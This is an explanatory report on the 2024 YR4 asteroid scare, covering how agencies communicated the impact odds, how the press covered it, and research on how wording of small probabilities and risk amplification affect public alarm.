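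The earliest dated item in the sample of coverage that Borzych compiled is NASA's post of 29 January, though the odds had been on public web pages for a month by then. It seems that the formal warning made the asteroid news, rather than the odds themselves. A day later, the Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* explained that the asteroid drew attention because it was the only one of more than 37,000 known near-Earth asteroids with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting Earth.

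### What officials said and what they held back

Richard Moissl, who heads planetary defence at the European Space Agency (ESA), told Fast that reporters were sending his agency many questions. He advised other European organisations in writing to answer reporters with the facts known at the moment, without speculating or anticipating later statements. He also advised them to point out that a 1% chance of impact "also means ~99% non-impact", and to explain that the data were still sparse and that astronomers were collecting more.

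NASA was more reserved. It published a blog post on 29 January and short updates on the social network X that each drew hundreds of thousands of views. Otherwise it made few statements early on, because it did not want to dramatise an impact that probably would not happen. Its staff needed approval from their superiors before posting anything, and the agency decided not to publicise any work on deflecting the asteroid. Fast also asked IAWN's members to go through their press offices and not to speculate about matters outside their own responsibilities.

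The three centres kept updating the odds in public throughout, and Borzych thinks the effort to agree on a single message delayed information by a few days at most. But it also meant that ESA published more than NASA, and somewhat earlier, and a few news outlets took NASA's silence to mean that the agency was not engaged. JPL's specialists have since suggested that NASA approve basic facts in advance, such as the current odds and the Torino rating, so that staff can post them without waiting.

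The main thing NASA held back was a map of the narrow corridor where 2024 YR4 could land if it hit Earth. IAWN's warning listed the regions along the corridor, which were the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. The attached diagrams showed the asteroid's orbit and its possible positions in space, but not the corridor on the ground. Lindley Johnson, Fast's predecessor, told outside organisations that it was too early to put such corridors online. NASA reasoned that a map of impact sites leaves out the much larger region of space through which the asteroid could pass safely.

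A rough calculation supports NASA's view. The corridor ran about halfway round the world, around 20,000 kilometres. A city on its centre line would be damaged if the asteroid came down within 50 kilometres in either direction along it, a 100-kilometre stretch that makes up 0.5% of the corridor. If every point on the corridor was equally likely and the chance of impact was 1.3%, that city's risk was around 1 in 15,000. People who see a red line drawn through their city will not guess that number, but a caption could include it.

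Maps still appeared in the news despite NASA's decision. An amateur used the public orbit to calculate the corridor and put a fairly accurate map online. Marco Micheli, who coordinated observations for ESA, told Borzych that a newspaper then redrew the corridor to include several countries that were not on the original. Some minor newspapers copied the error. An official map would at least have given editors a correct version to check against, though the newspaper that altered the amateur's map might have altered an official one too.

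### Why the space agencies did not start planning a mission

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) is the forum in which the world's space agencies would recommend a mission against a threatening asteroid. Under its criteria, planning should begin when an object is wider than 50 metres and has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. 2024 YR4 appeared to satisfy these criteria when the group met on 5 February 2025. Its chance of impact was 1.6%, the possible impact was less than eight years away, and most of its estimated size range was above 50 metres.

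SMPAG (2025) concluded that it was "premature" to recommend any mission. The group planned to keep monitoring the odds and reconsider in late April or early May, or sooner if the threat grew. Its chair repeated this conclusion to a UN subcommittee when the chance of impact was about 1.9%.

The group could wait because its thresholds are recommendations. ESA (2025) said the asteroid was still very close to the limits for both size and probability. The more important reason to wait was timing, since ground telescopes could follow 2024 YR4 until about April and the James Webb Space Telescope until May, but nobody would see it again until 2028. Waiting three months would give the planners the best estimate of the odds they could get for the next three years. NASA agreed and believed the delay would lose little time.

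That belief is open to some doubt. A mission study led by Brent Barbee of NASA found that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid in February 2027, well before its next pass by Earth in 2028. Barbee added that nobody can currently prepare such a mission so quickly. With so little time, three months would have mattered. He told Borzych that speed would have helped if the asteroid had faded from view with a 10% or greater chance of hitting Earth. IAWN had warned in January that this could happen.

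Despite the decision to wait, specialists at several agencies studied possible missions informally. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* reports that they considered diverting spacecraft already in flight, including NASA's Lucy and ESA's Hera, but none was suitable. These studies cost little and committed no government to anything, so waiting was sensible when the chance of impact was 1.6%, though it would have been harder to defend at 10%.

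The planners were also more restrained than in exercises, where they had traditionally begun to plan a mission once an asteroid reached level 1. Borzych reports that starting at that level proved premature in practice, and recommends changing the exercises to match. In the one real case so far, weeks of worldwide publicity did not push the experts to act earlier than they had intended.

### The peak and the fall

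A full Moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February, but newspapers kept running stories about the odds, which nobody could update until observations resumed. By then, the asteroid had faded so much that astronomers needed some of the world's largest telescopes to follow it well. On 18 February, JPL added two new measurements of the asteroid's position, one from a telescope in the Canary Islands and one from New Mexico, and its estimate of the impact probability rose to a peak of 3.1%.

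The chance of impact began to fall almost immediately. That evening Farnocchia told NASA that new measurements from Arizona would bring the figure down to 2.5%. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the estimated chance on 19 February. ESA's estimate went from 2.8% to 1.4% and then to 0.16% within a couple of days, and JPL's was well below 1% by 20 February. Some coverage lagged behind. On 19 February, the Washington Times published a story about the rising chance of impact, although the chance was already falling.

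Astronomers had also searched for 2024 YR4 in old images, the method that had ended the Apophis scare in 2004. They did not find it, although Micheli and colleagues describe one search that came close to helping. On 2 September 2016, the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona had photographed part of the region where the asteroid could have been, including the patch where it would have been if it were on course to hit Earth in 2032. Nobody could find it there. But it would have been barely bright enough to show up, so its absence did not meet the strict conditions that the monitoring centres had agreed on for counting a failed search as evidence. The published odds therefore left out a weak hint that the asteroid would miss. This caution was probably right, since a mistaken all-clear would have done far more damage than a few extra days of worry.

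IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) closed the official alert on 24 February. ESA put the chance of impact at 0.001% the next day, and the centres formally ruled out a 2032 impact on 8 March. By then, 63 observing stations had contributed 504 measurements.

### How the press reported it

Borzych gives the fullest account of the coverage. He interviewed 36 specialists and reviewed about 900 e-mails, as well as news reports, briefings and chat messages. He called the episode "generally a public relations success". In his view, most outlets, large and small, reported the facts about a low but real chance of impact, and only a small fraction of articles were sensational or misleading. His main example of such articles is the redrawn map.

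NASA was reviewing its own performance, and the review was commissioned by Fast and Johnson, who had run the agency's response. The contributors were scientists, engineers and officials, with no journalists among them. Borzych also mentions an examination of 70 major articles. The result he gives is that they gave substantial credit to NASA, ESA and JPL, and he does not report how many had frightening headlines or wrong numbers. His judgement that the coverage was mostly factual is therefore an informed impression by someone working for one of the parties.

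His own list of coverage has about 60 entries, including a few from space agencies and observatories. At least ten use "city killer" or "city-killing" in the headline or web address. These phrases describe the damage the asteroid could do but not how unlikely an impact was. A few entries are worse. Tech Times called the 60-metre asteroid a "world breaker". The Express announced that NASA had doubled the chance of an impact, which suggests that the agency had increased the danger rather than updated its estimate. On 19 February the New York Post said NASA was "plotting how to destroy" the asteroid, two weeks after the space agencies had decided not to plan a mission yet. Many of the other headlines simply reported that the odds had gone up or down.

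Several people outside NASA criticised the coverage more harshly than Borzych did. Nick James, an amateur astronomer, complained on a British Astronomical Association forum that editors were writing headlines to attract clicks. In *Asteroid 2024 YR4*, James wrote that David Rankin, an asteroid observer in Arizona, had made some reasonable remarks about the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon, which New Scientist mildly sensationalised before the popular papers gave them "the full treatment". BBC's *Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), a young people's guide to misleading posts, noted that a Daily Mail video on social media mentioned NASA in its cover text but not in the video itself, and that the post didn't link to an article with more information.

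Carson Fuls, who directs the Catalina Sky Survey, thought that much of the coverage had caused real fear. He said it is easy to scare people and hard to undo it afterwards. He worried that frightening stories about harmless asteroids would teach the public to ignore a serious warning, and he expected more such stories as new telescopes find more objects. Fuls, one of the 36 people Borzych interviewed, praised NASA's efforts to publish accurate information. He offered no measurements of public fear either, and polls taken at the time are a better guide to how many people were afraid.

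Fuls and Borzych may both be right, because an accurate article can still be frightening, and many people see only the headline. Michigan Public's all-clear story, *The odds of a 'city-killer' asteroid hitting Earth have fallen to zero* (2025), is a mild example. The alarming nickname is in the headline, but the article opens with a reminder that astronomers had called this outcome the most likely. An outside researcher could count headlines to settle how common each kind was, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

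Reactions online were mixed, and many people treated the risk lightly. Know Your Meme's *Asteroid YR4 2032 Impact* records jokes about the asteroid and its projected path, followed by a wave of "Nothing Ever Happens" memes when the danger passed. The comments under ESA's updates are mostly questions. Readers asked whether the Moon might deflect the asteroid towards Earth, why the diagrams showed a line rather than a cloud, and whether 0.16% was less than 1%. One person looked forward to watching the fireworks with popcorn. Another reasoned that if the chance kept growing at the same rate, it would pass 50% by 2032. This is a natural mistake after watching a number rise for three weeks, and the odds alone don't correct it. However, people who comment on a space agency's blog are not typical of the public.

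### The chance of hitting the Moon

After the danger to Earth ended, the asteroid still had a chance of hitting the Moon on the day it might have hit Earth. NASA put that chance at 1.7% in its all-clear post of February 2025. The figure rose to 3.8% after Webb observed the asteroid in March and to 4.3% after a last faint detection in May. NASA's planetary defence office and IAWN are not tasked with monitoring impacts on the Moon, so no formal warnings followed.

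*Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) estimated that a collision with the Moon would release about as much energy as 6.5 million tons of TNT and leave a crater about a kilometre wide. Nobody on the ground would have been in danger, but debris thrown off the Moon could have threatened satellites and any astronauts in the area.

Figures in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* allow a check of the 4.3% chance of a lunar impact. The Moon covered about 2,630 kilometres of the line of possible positions. The best estimate of the asteroid's position was about 9,800 kilometres from the middle of that stretch, with a standard error of 23,000 kilometres. If the possible positions follow a bell curve, about 4.2% of the curve falls on the Moon, which is close to the published value.

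Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for better data. But an international team found two short periods in February 2026 when the Webb telescope might detect the asteroid against enough well-measured stars to measure its position. Webb observed it on 18 and 26 February. The asteroid was fainter than any near-Earth object previously detected. Three groups measured the images separately to guard against mistakes, and their results agreed.

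The new positions reduced the standard error from 23,000 kilometres to 720. The best estimate was now about 20,000 kilometres, or 28 times the new standard error, from the nearest edge of the stretch of the line occupied by the Moon. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) announced that the risk was gone. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre on 22 December 2032, give or take 800. The observations also ruled out a very small remaining chance of an Earth impact in 2047.

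## How do news reports put small probabilities in context, and what helps readers?

Borzych judged that most reports on 2024 YR4 were factual, and Fuls thought that much of the coverage had frightened people, but neither counted articles. Researchers who want firmer evidence use content analysis, which means collecting every article that fits a stated rule and checking each for the same features, such as whether it gives odds or quotes a scientist. Few have done this for asteroids, so most of the evidence on how newspapers handle small risks comes from studies of how they cover disease, technology and terrorism.

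### Studies of coverage

Felicity Mellor found in *Negotiating uncertainty* (2010) that journalists who write about asteroids mostly accept the astronomers' account of what the problem is and how to describe it. The astronomers nevertheless worried that the press was undermining their authority. Mellor also argued that the astronomers relied on numerical risk assessments even where these did not apply or were misleading.

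This finding is compatible with the BBC's 2002 report of an asteroid "on a collision course", because a reporter can accept the scientists' framing and still exaggerate. The BBC took the asteroid, the date and the idea of a threat from the astronomers' web pages, but got the probability wrong.

Knight Science Journalism, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised a front-page New York Times story published after the 2013 Chelyabinsk explosion. Everyone the story quoted on the need for protection already worked on asteroids as a threat. It reported that about 20,000 asteroids and comets came close enough to destroy cities or even end all life, without saying how likely any of them was to hit or that small impacts are far more common than large ones. This is a single article, but it fits Mellor's description, because the reporter followed the experts closely without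 giving readers the odds.

The largest study, Rooke's 2020 University of Kent doctoral thesis *Changes to the amplification of risk information within the British press*, tested a common belief that reporting on risk was at its worst around 2000 and then improved. Rooke collected 63,423 articles on health, science and environmental risks, published in British national dailies between 1985 and 2017. He counted the articles and their uses of sensational and political language. He then took 1,490 of the most heavily amplified stories and recorded how they expressed certainty, uncertainty, blame, trust, stigma and dread. He also interviewed 20 journalists.

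| Period | Amplification | What Rooke found |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1994 | Low | Few articles, and much uncertainty in them |
| 1995–2004 | High | Articles rose from 803 in 1995 to a peak of 3,187 in 2000; many confident claims |
| 2005–2014 | Low | Many articles, but with more uncertainty and more academic sources |
| 2015–2017 | Possibly high | A record 3,514 articles in 2015; more opinion pieces |

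The journalists attributed the 1990s change to mad cow disease. After the government admitted that the disease could pass to humans, newspapers distrusted official assurances and gave pressure groups more space. From about 2005, reporters turned to academic scientists, who spoke more tentatively. The gap between uncertain and certain statements widened from 16.6% to 48.9%.

British coverage became more amplified, then less so, and may have been becoming more amplified again when the study ended. The evidence for the last change is thin, since the gap narrowed by only 1.9% in three years, and Rooke calls these observations somewhat speculative. Certainty is also a poor measure of alarm, because a minister insisting that beef is safe sounds as certain as a campaigner insisting that it is deadly. The 1,490 stories Rooke read most closely were the most amplified, so they cannot show what an ordinary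 report was like.

Most of the asteroid scares from 1998 to 2004 fell in the period when Rooke's figures were high. The 1999 AN10 affair fits his explanation, distrust of official assurances, well because newspapers focused more on a supposed cover-up than on the odds. The other scares had little to do with such distrust. His figures also stop eight years before 2024 YR4.

Kristen Swain, of the University of Mississippi, studied coverage of a rare but deadly danger, the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. She analysed 833 stories from 272 newspapers, the Associated Press, National Public Radio and four television networks. Outrage, speculation and unnamed sources were prominent. Many stories explained what anthrax is and how it spreads, but few compared the risk with others, gave specific advice or explained how investigators reached their conclusions. The outrage probably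 has little bearing on asteroid coverage, because the letters were a deliberate attack. The lack of explanation is more relevant, because readers who do not know how astronomers calculate the odds will naturally take a rise from 1% to 3% as a sign that the asteroid is getting closer to hitting.

### Social amplification of risk

Rooke based his coding on the social amplification of risk, an idea that Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues put forward in 1988. They wanted to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public concern, while others that experts consider serious cause little. They described a process with several stages:

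1. An event, or a report of one, produces information. For an asteroid, this may be a new impact probability on a monitoring centre's website.
2. Scientists, officials, journalists and campaigners select from the information, interpret it and pass it on. Kasperson and colleagues called them "stations", and each can strengthen or weaken part of the message.
3. People interpret what reaches them in the light of what they already believe, and respond. They may worry, look for more information, demand action or ignore it.
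4. Their responses have "ripple effects" on people who were never in danger, such as new regulations, lost sales or distrust of an institution.
5. These effects make news in turn, and the process can begin again.

The 2003 QQ47 scare went through most of these stages in two days, from odds on a web page to a press release, doomsday headlines and an accusation of raising a false alarm. The process can also make a risk seem smaller, since most asteroids that reach level 1 on the Torino Scale never get into the newspapers.

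The main criticism is that the word "amplification", which comes from electronics, suggests that experts' estimates are a true signal that society then distorts. The anthropologist Steve Rayner and others objected that experts' estimates also depend on judgement, and that the public may reasonably care about things the estimates leave out, such as who is to blame and whom to trust. The assumption that experts' estimates are the true signal is widespread. For example, a literature review from the Reuters Institute treats the key issue as whether the media and the public accurately reflect the experts' calculation of risk.

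For asteroids, the objection is weak when applied to the impact probability, which three centres calculate separately. It is much stronger for the background risk, where expert estimates for objects the size of 2024 YR4 differ by a factor of about thirty. A reporter following experts could therefore call the asteroid either exceptionally dangerous or less dangerous than the background. The framework is also hard to prove wrong, because it allows for a public response of any size. It is most useful as a list of places where a story might have changed.

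### How context gets lost

Many readers see only part of a newspaper story. Physics Today described a Wall Street Journal graphic from early 2013 about 2012 DA14, an asteroid due to pass close to Earth. The text said plainly that the asteroid would not hit, but a section labeled "Packing a Punch" gave the energy that an impact would release. Both statements were correct, but a reader who glanced only at that section would see how powerful an impact would be without learning that the asteroid would miss.

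Size comparisons cause a similar problem. By February 2025, news reports were regularly describing 2024 YR4 as a "city killer" or a potential apocalypse, according to The Independent. An asteroid's size stays the same while its odds of impact change, so a headline that relies on "city killer" leaves out the day's news, which is the change in the odds.

Reporters can also choose between two hazard scales, which can rank the same asteroids differently. 2002 NT7 rated higher than 2024 YR4 on the Palermo Scale but lower on the Torino Scale, so a reporter looking for a record can use whichever scale shows one. Mulligan and Chapman noted that CNN switched from the Palermo Scale to the Torino Scale within hours during the 2002 scare, and that later coverage remained confusing.

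They recommended that astronomers copy seismologists, who argued fiercely among themselves about how to measure earthquakes but gave the public one consistent kind of number. They also pointed out that a useful warning scale includes advice on what different groups should do. But hardly anyone has a feel for a 3 on the Torino Scale, and no asteroid scale can be as familiar as earthquake magnitudes. As Thomas observed, earthquakes of magnitude 6 or even 8 happen every year, so people have something to compare a new one with.

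Asteroid stories seldom mention background risk. The Independent did, telling readers that even when the risk from the reported asteroid was at its peak, Earth was at greater risk from some other, unknown object. This is true only if the Palermo Scale's disputed background rate is right.

News reports more often compare the risk with familiar dangers, which can mislead even when both numbers are right. GZERO Media opened a story on 2024 YR4 by saying that an impact was more likely than "your chances of dying in a commercial plane crash". Two paragraphs later it gave a 2.3% chance of impact and about a 98% chance of a miss. The opening compared the chance of an impact somewhere on Earth with the reader's own chance of dying in a crash. Most readers lived far from where the asteroid could have hit, so their own chance of dying from it was close to zero.

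In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) deliberately make the same kind of comparison, and say so. They simulated five million asteroids over 150 years, and three hit Earth. Scaling this to the estimated 22,800 real near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres gives one impact in about 11,000 years. Three hits are too few for a precise estimate, and other recent estimates of the impact rate are around half as high. Over an average lifetime of 71 years, the chance of an impact somewhere on Earth is about 0.65%. The chance that a particular American will be struck by lightning in the same time is about 0.006%, so the impact is roughly a hundred times more likely.

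The result changes if both risks are measured for one person. If every such impact affected a million of the world's 8.1 billion people, a given person's lifetime chance of being affected would be about 1 in 1.25 million, some 75 times lower than the chance of being struck by lightning. The rare giant impacts that could affect everyone would raise this chance. Nugent and colleagues count impacts anywhere on Earth because an impact would be a historic event that distressed people far away. But a headline saying that asteroid impacts are more likely than lightning strikes would give most readers the wrong idea of their own danger.

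### False asteroid stories

Some stories are untrue. In *Preventing and correcting spread of misinformation about near-Earth objects*, Boslough, Brown and colleagues (2026) sort such errors by how long they last. Errors in breaking news usually survive for hours or days. Claims from badly reviewed scientific papers last longer, because specialists have to publish rebuttals. Other errors last for generations, and eventually even scientists repeat them as fact.

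In May 2014 someone posted on CNN iReport, a site for unchecked contributions from the public, that a giant asteroid had a "1-in-2.04" chance of hitting Earth in 2041. There was no scientific forecast behind the claim. The stated chance, 49%, was sixteen times the highest that 2024 YR4 ever had. The page carried CNN's logo, and nearly 300,000 people viewed it before CNN removed it more than a day later, after the astronomer Phil Plait had drawn attention to it.

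Three months earlier the company Slooh, which streams views from telescopes, had promoted a broadcast about a "near miss" by the asteroid 2000 EM26. More than a million people watched, but the telescopes failed to find the asteroid. Boslough took part in the broadcast. Afterwards he and two other scientists corresponded with Joel Achenbach of the Washington Post, who published a correction under the headline "Asteroid did not nearly hit Earth, actually". In June Slooh held another broadcast, about an asteroid its promoters had nicknamed "The Beast". The Arecibo radar team replied on Twitter that astronomers do not use nicknames for asteroids.

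A correction may not reach the people who saw the first version. About 80 minutes after the Chelyabinsk explosion, the Russian news service RT published a story that mentioned UFO fears and suggested the explosion was linked to the asteroid 2012 DA14, which was due to pass Earth that day. Boslough and Chodas realized that the object had come from the direction of the Sun, so it could not be connected with the asteroid. Chodas had a firm statement ready for other experts less than five hours after the explosion. RT later removed the speculation from its page, but copies of the original kept circulating.

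The longest-lived example concerns the Tunguska explosion. In 1933 a Russian scientist, I. S. Astapovich, wanted a rough estimate of the explosion's energy and guessed that it had flattened 80 million trees over 8,000 square kilometres. The true area was about a quarter of that. A British writer repeated the guess as fact the following year, and it later spread to a creationist journal, a BBC news story and eventually a NASA web page. The inflated figure makes asteroids sound worse, but it also makes explosions like Tunguska seem rarer than they are, because it implies a larger object and larger objects hit less often.

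Boslough and colleagues also briefly warn against relying on language models to check facts. They call the models "amplifiers, not sources" and say the models can repeat an error far from where it started.

Boslough and colleagues also describe a false story that ended in deaths. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves, believing that a spacecraft was following Comet Hale-Bopp and would carry away their souls. A radio host had promoted the spacecraft rumour. The case shows that false claims about objects in space can be dangerous to people already inclined to believe them, but it had nothing to do with the chance of an impact. Boslough and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate types of error, so the cases do not show what share of asteroid news is false.

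### Experiments on wording

Researchers have tested many ways of stating small probabilities, but nearly always using examples about diseases and drugs. None of the wording experiments described here used an asteroid. Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, did run a survey experiment on asteroids, but it was about public opinion and planetary defence.

The best-known result is the "1-in-X" effect, which Pighin and colleagues named in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011). They found that people saw "1 in 200" as larger and more alarming than "5 in 1000", although the two are equal. A verbal analogy did not reduce the effect, but the effect disappeared when people also saw an icon array, a grid of small figures with the affected ones marked. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues confirmed the effect in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think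 Phenomenon* (2014) but found it weaker than first reported. One explanation is that a single case is easier to picture. In small experiments with about 125 people each, Savadori and Pighin found in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (2025) that people could visualise "1-in-X" ratios more easily than equivalent ratios in other formats.

Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, tested percentages as well. Their four surveys had 5,520 British participants in all. In the last, with 2,500 people, participants saw several chances of dying from an infection and rated each on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". The researchers converted the position of the slider to a number from 0 to 100. For risks between 1% and 20%, the ratings differed by format as follows:

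| Format | A 5% risk in this format | Average rating, compared with a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Out of 100 | 5 in 100 | About 10 points higher |
| Out of 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 | About 13 points higher |
| 1 in X | 1 in 20 | About 30 points higher |

The 30-point gap probably overstates what happens when a newspaper prints a single figure. At 1%, the "out of 100" group and the "1 in X" group both read the same words, "1 in 100", but gave very different ratings on average because they were comparing the figure with the others they had seen. The difference disappeared among people who saw the 1% risk first. A percentage probably still sounds somewhat smaller than "1 in 100". Freeman and colleagues found support for this when they asked people to estimate a risk themselves. People gave higher numbers as percentages than as frequencies, as if each percentage point felt smaller to them than one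 person in a hundred.

Wording affects people's decisions less than it affects how likely they think a risk is. Sirota and Juanchich, in *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, ran three experiments with 1,912 British adults. For example, some read that a trip to Kenya carried a 1 in 13 risk of malaria, while others read that the risk was 10 in 130. The "1-in-X" version raised the perceived probability by 0.36 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. It also raised the odds that people would cancel the trip or refuse a drug by a factor of 1.32. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise have refused, about 36 would refuse with the "1-in-X" wording.

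Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, found no such effect on yes-or-no decisions in two experiments with 1,318 people. They also found that people judge a severe outcome to be more likely than a mild one with the same odds. This bias adds to the "1-in-X" effect, so people overestimated most when a severe disease appeared with a "1-in-X" ratio. An asteroid strike that could destroy a city is a severe outcome, so "1 in 100" may be a poor choice for a headline about one. But unlike a traveller who can cancel a holiday in Kenya, most people who read about an asteroid have no comparable decision to make.

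*Words or numbers?*, a review of research on the side effects of drugs, reports that people thought side effects were more likely when they read a label such as "common" or "rare" than when they read the actual frequency. The review pooled ten comparisons with 892 observations. The average difference was between 0.8 and 1.4 points on the rating scales, though the result for "rare" came from a single comparison. This supports the 2005 changes to the Torino Scale. Until then, levels 2 to 4 had carried the phrase "meriting concern", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming*. A calmer label is an improvement, but readers still need the percentage beside it.

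A grid that combines likelihood and damage, like the one astronomers use to work out a Torino rating, may not help readers. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested such grids in two experiments with 2,699 people and found that the grids were not always better than plain text.

Stating the chance of a good outcome can make people less worried. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* found that, in three of four scenarios, participants rated side effects as likelier when they read the chance of having them than when they read the chance of avoiding them. Ratings were also higher when the chance was given as a frequency rather than a percentage. Freeman and colleagues found that people who saw only the chance of survival were slightly less concerned about risky activities than those who saw the chance of death (4.61 against 4.89 on a seven-point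 scale), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More importantly, the odds of correctly reporting the number out of 10,000 were about half as high with the survival version as with a text version that gave the chance of death. A headline that gives only a "99% chance of a miss" could therefore reassure people partly by making the risk harder to understand. ESA's advice to give both figures avoids this, although these experiments did not test the two together.

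Participants in a COVID-19 study by Freeman and colleagues found it less useful to see the likelihood of unrelated risks than to see how the disease threatened people of different ages and states of health. Adding the risk from flu to a chart did not noticeably change how worried people were. Nugent and colleagues chose lightning and car crashes as comparisons because readers know them, but did not test them on readers. The COVID-19 results suggest that a past asteroid with similar odds might be a better comparison.

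### An alarming report rewritten

*How Do Scientists Calculate the Probability That an Asteroid Could Hit Earth?* (Georgia Tech, 2025), an asteroid researcher's article about 2024 YR4, explains the orbit calculation clearly. The researcher recalls that accurate information had not always been enough for people to understand what it meant. Yet the article describes a 1% chance of impact as one in 100, "kind of rare, but still too close for comfort" when a collision "could devastate Earth". This passage uses a "1-in-X" ratio and two vague verbal labels, but omits the 99% chance of a miss. It also greatly exaggerates the damage, since an asteroid 60 metres wide could devastate a city but not the planet.

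With the information available in late January 2025, a newspaper could have written this instead:

> **Asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and a 99% chance of missing**
>
> Astronomers have found an asteroid with about a 1% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Out of 1,000 asteroids with the same odds, around 10 would hit and 990 would miss. The asteroid, 2024 YR4, is probably 40 to 90 metres across. If it hit, it could cause damage up to 50 kilometres from the impact site, but it is too small to threaten the whole planet. The odds will change as telescopes measure its path more precisely. They may rise to 10% or more in the coming weeks, but astronomers think it more likely that they will fall below 1%. In 2004 the odds for the asteroid Apophis reached 2.7%, and astronomers soon ruled out that impact. Nobody needs to do anything now. Astronomers will be able to observe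 2024 YR4 until about April and will publish new odds during that time.

The headline and first paragraph use percentages and give both outcomes. Freeman and colleagues advise balancing a percentage with a format that makes the risk seem higher, and "10 in 1,000" does this because a frequency creates a somewhat stronger impression. They suggested a number out of 10,000, but the risks they considered were often much smaller than 1%. A grid of 1,000 dots with ten coloured in would suit the story better than a picture of a burning city.

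A comparison with Apophis replaces those with plane crashes and lightning strikes because the experiments support comparisons within the same hazard. It may reassure people too much, since one asteroid's miss is no evidence that the next will miss, and an editor could reasonably leave it out. No experiment supports including the sentence about rising odds, but readers who expect the odds to rise have less reason to think, when they do, that the asteroid is now heading for Earth.

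## Does such coverage alarm the public?

Someone who reads about an asteroid might look it up, worry about it, or want the government to act, and each of these can happen without the others. Many people read about distant disasters without fearing for themselves, and many want a well-funded fire brigade without worrying much about fires. Web traffic and support for spending on asteroid defence are therefore poor evidence of fear.

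### Attention

Impact scares attract attention. Journalists produced well over 100 reports on 2024 YR4 with help from NASA staff or information from the agency, according to Borzych. They often asked why the odds kept changing. A journalist in Scientific American described the public as "increasingly befuddled" by the changes, but that was an impression, and people can be confused without being frightened.

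Internet searches are a more objective measure, but they reflect curiosity as well as fear. Searches for Apophis surged at the start of 2010, just after the head of Russia's space agency said his country might send a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid. Astronomers had ruled out a 2029 impact five years earlier. The danger had not grown, so people were responding to the news. Google's public search tool also scales each term against its own peak, so it shows when interest rose but not how many people were interested. Nobody seems to have published a study of searches for 2024 YR4 that separates worried readers from curious ones.

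Between scares, most people know little about the subject. *A Call for Education and Innovation in Planetary Defense* (Shahady, 2017) reported low public awareness of the groups that work on asteroid defence and of what they can do. Shahady worked for an aerospace company with an interest in the subject, but later evidence supports the finding. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into an asteroid and changed its orbit, which made news around the world. Five months later, only 28% of the people Melamed and colleagues surveyed had heard of it.

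### Worry

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction. For an asteroid impact, 37% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 66% for nuclear weapons and 52% for climate change. But 25% said the same about an alien invasion, so people who tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" may not be very worried. Naming a cause also seems to raise reported concern. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, only 43% were concerned about human extinction, well below the figure for nuclear weapons alone.

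YouGov has also used a stricter question, which asks people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. In Britain, 26% chose a meteor strike in 2016 (YouGov, *Brits agree with Donald Trump*, 2016) and 25% did in January 2022 (YouGov, 2022; 1,747 people surveyed). In the United States, 22% chose a meteor or asteroid in August 2025, six months after the 2024 YR4 scare (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This figure gives no sign of lasting alarm, but there is no earlier American result to compare it with, and a fright that lasted two weeks in February would probably have faded by August.

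The two questions even produced opposite age patterns. In 2023, younger Americans were more likely than older ones to be concerned about an impact, but in 2025 only 13% of those under 30 chose an asteroid as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 24% of those aged 65 and over. Both questions were also about the end of humanity, which an asteroid 60 metres wide could not cause, so someone who feared for a single city in February 2025 would have had no reason to mention it.

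A 2010 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, avoided that problem but did not specify the asteroid's size. It found that 31% of Americans expected an asteroid to hit Earth by 2050. That expectation is correct if "asteroid" includes the car-sized rocks that arrive every year, so the answers are weak evidence of fear unless respondents had a particular size in mind.

Polls can detect sudden alarm when someone has asked the same question shortly before. YouGov surveyed Britons about extinction in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, and repeated the question after the invasion. The share choosing nuclear war rose from 43% to 61%, while the shares choosing other causes hardly changed. No comparable pair of polls seems to exist for an impact scare. Sampling error would hide a rise of less than four or five percentage points even in a pair of polls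 the size of YouGov's 2025 survey. Larger samples would help, and so would questioning the same people twice. Repeat questioning would also show who had become worried and whether they had followed the news.

### Demand for action

Americans consistently support watching for asteroids. In a Pew survey of 10,329 adults, 60% said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and another 30% called it important but a lower priority (Kennedy and Tyson 2023, *Americans’ Views of Space*). It ranked first among nine tasks, ahead of monitoring the climate (50%) and sending astronauts to the Moon (12%) or Mars (11%). Men and women gave almost the same answers, and Democrats (64%) were only slightly more likely than Republicans (57%) to call it a top priority.

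Five years earlier, the figure for asteroids was 62%, in a survey of 2,541 people that Axios' *By the numbers* (2018) also covered. Support was therefore high and stable in years without a major impact scare, so its level can't be taken as a sign of alarm. Respondents also didn't have to choose among tasks, because Pew Research Center (2023) had them rate each one separately and they could call as many as they liked a top priority.

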